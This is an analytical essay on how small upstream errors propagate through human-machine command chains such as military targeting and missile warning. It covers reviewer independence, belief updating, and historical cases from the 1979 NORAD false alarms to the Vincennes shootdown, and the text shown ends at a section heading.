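# How Small Early Errors Become Large Failures in Human-Machine Command Systems

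## How an early error moves through a chain of decisions

A human-machine command system is an organisation in which people and machines share the work of turning information into action. Air defence crews, military targeting staffs and electricity grid control rooms all work this way. Sensors and databases supply data, software sorts and combines it, analysts interpret the result, and a commander or operator decides what to do. A decision chain is the series of human and machine stages from the first data to the final action, each using what earlier stages produced. An upstream error is a mistake or bias that enters at an early stage and that later stages treat as fact.

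Early errors are often small, such as a clerk leaving an old address in a file or a program rounding a number. The puzzle is how an error like this gets past several later stages, including some that exist only to catch errors, and leads to an attack on the wrong building or aircraft.

### The stages of a chain

Suppose an army's intelligence database lists a building as an enemy supply depot. The entry was correct when an analyst wrote it, but the enemy has since moved out, a food wholesaler has moved in, and nobody has updated the entry. Targeting software matches the entry with a recent satellite image of lorries at the loading bay and puts the building near the top of a ranked list. An analyst opens the file, sees a depot with lorries outside, and nominates the building for attack. A commander reads the nomination and approves it, and an aircraft bombs the wholesaler.

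This chain has five stages: the source (the database and the satellite), the software, the analyst, the commander and the action. The error is one outdated line in the source. Everyone at the later stages may have followed their own procedures correctly.

The software here is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain that such software can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action. They contrast it with an autonomous weapon, which can go from identifying a target to striking it without human input. A false identification by decision-support software does harm only if people act on it, so the human stages are the remaining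 barrier. How well they stop errors depends on what the people in them can find out.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches a fuller chain built on current AI. The software fuses intercepted communications, satellite imagery and social media posts into a ranked target list, and each entry gives a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When new intelligence indicates the target is about to move, the analyst asks for fresh options using only the forces already on station, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh them. A human still authorises the strike, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has by then framed the choice.

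A kill chain is the military term for the sequence from detecting a possible target, through attacking it, to assessing the result. The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrinal manual *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) describes how a planned target moves through this sequence. Staff open an electronic folder on the proposed target and fill it in until it meets the standard for a candidate list. A validation authority then decides whether it is a proper target. The authority may first ask the wider intelligence community to vet the candidate, but the rules do not require it. Validated targets go on to a nomination list, a commander approves a prioritised list, and tasking orders send forces against the approved targets. Planned targeting looks days or weeks ahead. For targets that turn up late, the manual describes a faster process that takes hours.

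An outdated entry could pass through all these stages uncorrected. The same manual describes one national intelligence database, known as MIDB, that holds all the target lists, all the no-strike lists and the text in the target folders. An analyst who checks a building against the no-strike list is therefore using the same database that supplied the target.

### Absorbing, passing on and amplifying

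A stage that receives an error can absorb it, so that it never reaches the next stage; pass it on unchanged; or amplify it, making it larger or more firmly believed. The terms "absorb" and "amplify" come from safety research. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a guide to describing how work actually gets done, calls earlier activities upstream and later ones downstream, and notes that linked activities can absorb or amplify each other's variations.

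In the depot example, the analyst would absorb the error by asking for a street-level photograph and seeing the wholesaler's sign. The software passes the error on if it copies the word "depot" from the database to the list. It amplifies the error if it drops the date of the entry, or if it turns an old label and some lorries into a high confidence score. The lorries belong to the wholesaler, but the old label makes them look like military traffic.

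Passing an error on is easy to underrate because it looks like competent work. Hollnagel counts an output as precise when it meets the needs of the next activity, and as imprecise when the recipient has to interpret it, verify it or compare it with other data. Imprecise outputs take more time to use, but they prompt somebody to check them. Exact coordinates for the wrong building give the officer who chooses the bomb everything the task requires, so nothing prompts that officer to check them.

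The National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014) gives a psychological reason for the same difficulty. It separates slips, in which a person does something other than what they intended, from mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. Comparing the action with the intention reveals a slip but not a mistake, because in a mistake the two match. A strike assessment will show the slip if a pilot hits the building next to the depot, but it will record a success if the pilot hits the depot as ordered, even when the order was wrong.

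### Three meanings of compounding

Writers on these systems often say that errors compound, cascade or amplify. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a synthesis of earlier research, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn that one AI agent's outputs often become another's inputs, so errors can spread and grow until they are hard to detect or attribute. This is plausible, but "grow" could mean several things, each requiring different evidence and a different remedy.

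An early error can move through a chain of decisions in three senses. It can get past every check, even if it doesn't grow and nobody becomes more sure of it. People can also grow more confident in the error as it moves along, usually because they meet it again and take the repetition for confirmation. Finally, the error can lead to a large action at the end of the chain, even if the error and people's confidence in it are no greater than they were at the start.

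The three can vary independently. If the army in the example had used its list only to choose buildings to photograph, the outdated line would have survived just as well, but the only harm would have been a wasted photograph. If a commander used the same line to choose a bombing target, people would die. Consequences also depend on how much time remains to reconsider, which is why later sections return to tight coupling, the property of a system whose stages follow one another too fast or too directly for correction. An upstream error can also corrupt the safeguards meant to limit the harm. For example, an estimate of civilian casualties at the "depot" will be too low if the estimator believes that soldiers work there.

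Hollnagel would object to part of this picture. He argues that the variation in any single activity is rarely large enough to explain a bad outcome alone, but that small everyday adjustments in several activities can combine to produce a result out of all proportion to any of them. He is wary of cause-and-effect chains generally, and his models deliberately leave the order of activities open. His objection is persuasive, because the outdated line had no effect until lorries appeared, the software dropped a date and an analyst was too busy to ask for a photograph. Blanchard and Bruun also note that the phases of targeting may repeat, run in both directions or overlap. A decision chain is therefore a simplification. It helps to trace one piece of false information and ask who could have stopped it, but it does not show that the false information was the only cause.

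### How many errors survive

We can calculate how many errors survive a series of reviews. For example, a database holds 1,000 target records, 10 of them wrong. Three reviewers examine every record in turn, and each catches 80% of the wrong records that reach them.

If the reviewers' misses are independent, so that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance that the next will miss, the chance that a wrong record escapes all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. Of ten wrong records, an average of 0.08 would get past all three. If the army repeated the exercise twelve times, it could expect about one wrong record to get through.

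Now suppose the reviewers can consult only the record itself. The depot's entry is complete, consistent and correctly formatted, but it is out of date, and nothing in it shows this. All 10 wrong records remain after three reviews, and more reviews of the same kind would not catch them. This is a shared-source error, an error in information that several later checks rely on, so none of them can reveal it.

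Most real cases probably lie in between. If 30% of the errors are invisible to every reviewer and each reviewer catches 80% of the rest, three of the 10 wrong records get through regardless. The other seven are reduced to 7 × 0.008, or 0.056, so about 3.06 wrong records remain.

| Average number of wrong records left | At the start | After one review | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
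| Reviewers miss independently | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Reviewers see only the faulty record | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30% of errors are invisible to all | 10 | 4.4 | 3.28 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

In the mixed case, the first review catches most of the errors that are ever caught, and the fourth catches almost none, because about 98% of the errors left after three reviews are ones no reviewer could have seen. Better reviewers would not help much either. Three reviewers who never missed a visible error would still leave three wrong records.

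An army that tests its reviewers can easily miss this. Suppose it plants typing mistakes in some records and finds that each reviewer catches 80% of them. Multiplying the miss rates gives an expected 0.08 wrong records, but the true figure is about 38 times higher. The test measured the reviewers fairly, but it included only errors that a reader can see on the page.

The sum also leaves out the good records that reviewers wrongly reject. If each of the three threw out 1% of the 990 correct records, the army would lose about 29 of them. The people and programs in a chain also introduce errors of their own. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which concerns AI models used as evaluators in medicine, gives the chance of at least one error as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *k* is the number of stages and *p* is the probability that each one errs. Three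 stages that are each right 85% of the time have a 39% chance of producing at least one error, and the review recommends stopping at three stages unless the designers can justify more. Another stage therefore makes a chain safer only if it removes more errors than it introduces.

### How belief grows

Calculating how beliefs change requires a different method. The National Research Council describes the standard approach, in which a decision maker assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it with every observation. The arithmetic is easiest when the probabilities are expressed as odds.

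An air defence crew sees an unidentified aircraft. One in ten such contacts turns out to be hostile, so the probability that this one is hostile starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The crew then receives a report that is three times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is harmless. This triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A second report of the same strength from an independent source raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%, and a third raises them to 27 to 9, or 75%.

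Suppose instead that there was only one observation. A radar operator reports that the aircraft is hostile. A watch officer repeats the judgement over another channel, and someone who hears the officer changes the symbol on the main display. The crew now has three indications that the aircraft is hostile, but the last two would have followed the operator's report whether or not it was correct, so they add no information and should leave the odds unchanged. The evidence justifies a 25% probability that the aircraft is hostile, but a crew that counts all three reports will put it at 75%.

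A commander whose rule is to fire above 50% would hold fire given the lower figure and shoot given the higher one. Of 100 contacts with this evidence, 75 would be harmless.

The error here was in how the reports were counted, and it could have happened without anything false entering the chain. The operator may have read the radar correctly and given an honest opinion that deserved some weight. This is the clearest difference between belief and survival, and it means that cleaning up the source data would not have helped the crew, but knowing where each report came from would. More generally, the National Research Council says that a decision maker with several sources needs a model of how they relate to one another.

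Modern databases make it harder to know whether matching entries come from independent sources. According to the U.S. Marine Corps manual, MIDB consists of component databases that continuously replicate worldwide, across several networks and security levels. An analyst who finds the same entry on two networks is therefore seeing copies of a single record.

People also tend to update in one direction. According to the National Research Council, a working hypothesis helps a team pick out relevant data, but the team may then discard contrary data as irrelevant. In the example, an equally strong, independent report against the hypothesis should cut the odds by a factor of three. A crew at 75% should drop to 50%, and a crew that had counted correctly should drop from 25% back to 10%. If the first crew explains the report away, it stays at 75%. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's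 cue, or the absence of one, instead of weighing other evidence, can have a similar effect when the hypothesis comes from a screen.

### Why more reviewers add little

An independent check uses information or methods not derived from the thing it is checking. A new photograph from the street provides one, but a second analyst who reads the depot's folder does not, however careful or senior that analyst is.

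A standard estimate is that *k* reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. Nine reviewers count as nine if their errors are uncorrelated and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. If *r* is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many reviewers are added.

The clearest recent measurements come from panels of AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The benchmark counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6.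 The first five models supplied 1.96 of the votes, and the other four added 0.22. All nine models agreed in 319 of 1,000 cases, and in those cases they were right 90.9% of the time, or odds of about 10 to 1. Independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous, or about 10,000 to 1.

Questions that are hard for everyone explain only a small part of the shortfall. Most of it remained after Kohli accounted for the difficulty of each item, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of it.

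Using better models, or models from different companies, does not necessarily prevent shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses, and found that a main panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested three leading models from three different providers. These were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, because the weaker models made errors on different items. But the three leading models alone had the most accurate majority vote on that benchmark, so independence is useful only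 if the reviewers are also reasonably accurate.

These figures do not carry over directly to a targeting staff. The models were judging sentences and chatbot answers, and neither study measured military reviewers, whose error correlation could be higher or lower. Hossain and colleagues add that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right. The pattern of diminishing returns does carry over. When reviewers share their mistakes, the first few supply nearly all the benefit. A shared-source error is the extreme case, in which the correlation on that error is 1 and any number of reviewers is worth no more than one.

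Choosing varied reviewers also does not give them access to the facts. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review, argues that a useful check needs both diversity and an external reference. A reviewer from another company may have different blind spots, but without a statement of what the code was meant to do, it can only compare the code with itself. Likewise, ten analysts with different backgrounds could read the depot's folder and learn nothing about the wholesaler.

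*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that a person who reasons over a subset of data chosen by an AI agent is in the same position as a prosecutor who receives incomplete evidence from a police officer. The officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor brings the charge. Her reasoning may be sound, but it does little to explain the wrongful charge, because the officer's selection of evidence had already determined the outcome. The comparison seems right when the reviewer cannot look beyond the file. However, a prosecutor can usually ask where the suspect was that night, and a commander with the time and means can ask for data the agent left out.

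Whether a check is independent also depends on the error it is meant to catch. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, tells units to ensure that the target information they receive is valid and accurate, and to verify details such as coordinates and elevations when direct electronic transfer fails. Comparing coordinates with the original order is a sound check against copying errors, but it cannot reveal a mistake about who occupies the building. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), on the use of AI evaluators in organisations, draws a similar lesson from recent work on panels, that counting evaluators matters less than finding out where independent evidence would change a decision.

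Chains end up with so few independent checks for understandable reasons. The same Air Force doctrine says that using one database for both targeting and intelligence collection may save time, particularly against targets that appear at short notice, and it describes several teams that draw on a joint targeting database within MIDB. A common source keeps those teams from working at cross purposes, but it also passes an outdated entry to all of them. An independent check takes time and money, since somebody has to send a drone, find a witness or consult a separate archive, and it usually confirms what the database already showed.

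The history that follows, beginning with the false missile warnings of 1979, tests these distinctions against what happened in real command systems.

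## False missile warnings and the first theories of system accidents, 1979–1993

Between October 1979 and June 1980, the American missile warning system falsely reported Soviet attacks several times. Investigators traced where the false information entered, who received it and why they stopped believing it, so these alarms are unusually good evidence about early errors. Social scientists also used them as test cases in a dispute over whether anyone can make such systems safe.

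### From sensor to conference call

Missile warnings began with satellites that detected the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars that tracked the missile. Computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's alternate site and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

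*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, calls the pairing of two physical effects a critical feature of the design. The three posts also received data directly from the satellites and one type of radar, which gave them an independent check on NORAD's results.

When something looked odd, officers held a conference call. A missile display conference brought in the duty officers at the command posts. A threat assessment conference added senior figures such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the President. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four threat assessment conferences followed, and nobody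 had ever convened a missile attack conference.

The first of the four was on 3 October 1979, when one of three radars on the West Coast reported a submarine-launched missile about to land off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military assistant, was on the call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom wrote that the duty officer did not bring in the defence secretary because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom was disturbed to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system". A few weeks earlier another radar had also reported with high confidence, and its track was accurate, but the object was space debris, so confidence that a radar was working was little evidence of what it had detected.

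### The test scenario of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The attack was a simulation for testing NORAD's computers that had somehow reached the live display. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, and began the procedures for a real raid.

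Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) enclosed the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies within a minute. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's duty officer had called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the interval at eight minutes, from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment.

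By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off in response to the alarm, as had the President's airborne command post, without him on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says instead that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was closer to the events, but he was also trying to reassure the President.

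A famous story about the November 1979 alarm may actually be about the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, recalled that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, so the later date seems more likely.

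Press reports blamed a wrongly loaded training tape. But Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that the inquiry could not reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. Brown had assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two incidents on successive days in March 1980 in which test data again entered the system as real. In one, a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. In the other, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The precautions had not kept test data out, but they had made it easier to recognise, and staff identified both errors at once, helped in the second case by 72 hours' notice of the test.

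NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate site. The move cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by GAO, the congressional audit office.

### The failing chip of June 1980

The next alarms started in the hardware. On 28 May 1980, a false display lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. A much longer one followed on 3 June. The sequence below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter.

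| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles |
| 18 seconds | The number rises, and soon reaches 200; SAC telephones NORAD, whose staff see nothing |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
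| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference that followed comes to an end |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the command posts' screens did not match.

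The fault was in a 46-cent chip in a small computer that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to show that the lines were working. They used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. When the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, the messages reported missiles that did not exist. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles, and the staff there could not see what they were transmitting.

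According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

NORAD installed a program to block further false warnings and then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the fault reappeared, the program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) says that officers dealt with this alarm without calling a threat assessment conference, although GAO says they held one. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

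The lasting repairs dealt with more than the chip. NORAD removed the missile counts from its line-checking messages and installed a screen showing what it sent out. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under its new rules, the officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers under most conditions.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines at every step. In 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements can both be true, because starting a bomber's engines when there is no attack is premature but reversible. GAO also reported that year that false events had not stopped.

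### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors, but he treated it as a false alarm. In an interview thirty years later, quoted in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he said that nobody would have objected if he had passed the warning on. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* traces the error to the satellite Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight as the flare of rocket motors.

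Petrov gave several reasons for not believing the warning. He had been trained to expect an all-out attack, and five missiles seemed too few. The satellite system was also fairly new and he did not fully trust it, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). Ground radars also showed nothing, but Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that they would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so at first he had to judge without them.

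Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm were not equally reliable. His argument from the number of missiles worked because the error happened to be small. A fault that showed 200 missiles, as NORAD's had, would have matched his training and might have convinced him. The radar evidence would have contradicted a false alarm of any size, but it arrived later. He was also right not to let the four additional launches change his mind, because they came from the same satellite system as the first and so were not independent confirmations.

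The American officers of 1979 were working in a calmer period, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that this helped them to be sceptical. Petrov's warning came in a tense period, a few weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. His case shows that an officer can disbelieve a warning at such a time, but it does not show how many others would have.

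### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation for failures of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in March 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the reactor, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was ordinary, but more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak.

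Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see or understand at the time. An assembly line is less complex because a breakdown mostly affects the next station, where everyone can see it. Tight coupling means that steps follow in a fixed order, nobody can pause them for long, and few substitutes exist if something fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait until next week.

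Missile warning had both properties. Few people would have guessed that a message meant to test a communication line could produce a false warning of an attack. Time was also very short, because a land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile could take less. SAC therefore started its bombers' engines before anyone had finished checking the warning.

Perrow held that when a system has both properties, some accidents are "normal", meaning that they follow from its structure, even if they are rare. One reason is that designers cannot anticipate every combination of small failures, and every safety device they add brings new parts that can interact with the old ones. The other is that complexity requires decentralised control, so that the people nearest a problem can investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires centralised control and drilled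 responses, because there is no time to improvise. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully meet both requirements, and argued that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow never gave a clear way to measure complexity or coupling. Without one, analysts may call a system complex just because it had a puzzling accident. The theory also gives no accident rate, so a long safe period is only weak evidence against it. It is more useful for identifying where a hidden interaction could do harm than for predicting accidents.

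### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous and complicated operations for years with very few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and US Navy aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes how a carrier's crew, whose young sailors leave after a few years, lands aircraft on a short, moving deck.

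Several practices seemed to matter. Crew members talked constantly over several channels, and experienced members listened for anything that sounded wrong, so many people checked each setting. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing, and had a duty to do so if they saw danger. Training was continuous, partly because the crew kept changing.

In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini offered an answer to Perrow's dilemma about authority. The organisations they studied followed rank and written procedure in quiet periods. When the pace rose, decisions moved to whoever had the relevant skill, and for certain emergencies everyone had a rehearsed role. An organisation might therefore be centralised at one time and decentralised at another.

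The events of June 1980 give this view some support. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD when their screen looked wrong, and officers at several posts compared what they saw. But a carrier's crew lands aircraft every day and learns quickly from mistakes, whereas a nuclear warning crew has never seen a real attack. The Berkeley researchers had also chosen organisations with good records. They did not compare them with organisations that used the same practices and still had accidents, so they could not show how much the practices contributed to safety.

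### Reason's layers

In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason described an organisation's defences as a series of layers, each with gaps. An accident happens when gaps in all the layers line up and a hazard passes through. Most safety specialists now use this description, which later became known as the Swiss cheese model. Reason also distinguished active failures, which people at the controls commit and which have immediate effects, from latent failures, which designers and managers create and which can go unnoticed for years.

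The weaknesses behind the June alarms long predated them. NORAD's designers had used the attack format for routine messages, provided no display of outgoing data and installed too few checks on it. SAC's rules required its duty officer to act on any warning. None of this did visible harm until the chip failed. A false warning then reached SAC undetected, and the duty officer acted on it. Officers stopped the error at the next stage by comparing the warning with the sensor data.

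The picture can mislead readers who assume the layers are independent, because an error in a shared source makes a hole in every layer that relies on it. A later section discusses the more basic objection that accidents are not chains of events.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against the record of American nuclear command. He derived contrasting expectations from them about safety priorities, backup systems, where authority lies and learning from mistakes. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the military had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred.

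Sagan nevertheless found a long series of close calls, several of which began with a safeguard. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Air Force turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to close a gap in its warning coverage. On 28 October, its operators were running a test tape of an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. NORAD's own test data reached a live screen seventeen years later.

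A second case concerned the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. SAC kept a bomber with nuclear weapons circling nearby so that, if the base fell silent, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken line. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. Had it hit the base, commanders might have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would have in a Soviet attack. The backup had therefore created a new way to produce a false warning.

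Sagan also doubted that the military learned well from its mistakes. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officials blamed cheap chips and individual operators when the false warnings pointed to deeper design problems. The White House had trouble finding out what had gone wrong. The State Department's *National Security Policy* records that Carter wrote on Brown's explanation of the November alarm that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately". David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, complained that Brown's paper made it impossible to work out what had happened.

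Sagan judged that Perrow's theory explained the record better. La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident, only that some organisations did far better than theory would predict. The disagreement is partly about how to interpret near misses. Brown saw the November alarm as proof that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way", while Sagan saw similar events as warnings about what could happen in worse circumstances.

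There were too few safe outcomes to show how risky these alarms were. If each threat assessment conference carried the same independent chance of ending in disaster, four safe ones would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 53% per conference. Using all 147 evaluations of possible threats lowers the limit to about 2%, which would still allow about three disasters every eighteen months. The real risk was surely much lower, judging by what officers knew and could check during each alarm.

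### Where the errors met a contradiction

In November 1979 and June 1980 the false information entered the system after the sensors, so anyone who looked at the direct sensor displays could see that it was wrong. In October 1979 and September 1983 a sensor gave a false reading, and other sensors did not confirm it. The order of reports could also help officers recognize a false warning. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) describes a computer error in a radar near the end of the warning sequence. Officers doubted from the start that it was an attack, presumably because a real missile would have set off earlier sensors first.

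In each case people caught the error because they had separate information and a few minutes to use it. Good judgement mattered, but Brown's "human safeguards" would have had much less to work with if every screen had drawn on NORAD's computers. Aircraft still took off in 1979 and engines still started in 1980, because those steps came before anyone compared the warning with other information, or followed automatically from a conference. The Soviet side could have read such steps as signs of a threat. Vance (1979) passed on a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who called the November alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might raise their own, a US defence official would not rule out a chain reaction.

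Separate sensors are also better at ruling out a missile than at explaining a real one. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the early path of one seemed to lead towards the United States. Officers held a threat assessment conference. Confirmation from a second sensor would not have settled the matter, because the missiles were real. Sagan asked what would have happened if a Soviet test had coincided with one of the false displays. The sensors would then have confirmed a launch, and the officers would have had only minutes to work out that it was not the one on their screens.

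## The USS Vincennes and the Patriot timing error, 1988–1991

Officers identified the false missile warnings of 1979 to 1983 by checking them against other sensors. In two later failures, information that could have prevented deaths also existed, but nobody used it in time. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, although the ship's computers held correct data about the airliner. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A rounding error caused the failure, and the US Army had known about the error's effects for two weeks.

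### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The fullest account of the first disaster is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, obtained the data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles. The tapes recorded radar measurements and the button presses of many operators, so his team could compare the crew's memories with the data second by second.

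The Vincennes and a frigate had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, on its regular trip to Dubai. Military aircraft used the same airport, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend, and ships had standing instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy. An operator looked for the flight in the airline timetable but did not find it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, blames this partly on the late departure, a time-zone difference and the darkness of the ship's control room.

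The radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away. About three minutes later an operator announced a possible F-14. The crew told the regional commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and he agreed on condition that they warned it first. At 20 miles Captain Will Rogers held back, because his crew had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. He then heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. He turned the firing key when it was about 12 miles away, and the first missile hit 38 seconds later.

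The flight lasted about seven minutes. Rogers knew of a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that the first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before that decision.

| | What crew members reported or remembered | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode II 1100, a military code linked with Iranian F-14s | Mode III 6760, and no military code |
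| Altitude | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising throughout, to 12,950 feet at missile launch |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Position | Veering away from the air route to attack | Inside the 20-mile-wide route, about 3.4 miles from its centre |

Fogarty found that the ranges and altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about 20 seconds before he turned the key. The false identification came early, before the false altitude, and the two errors arose in different ways.

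### A code from another aircraft

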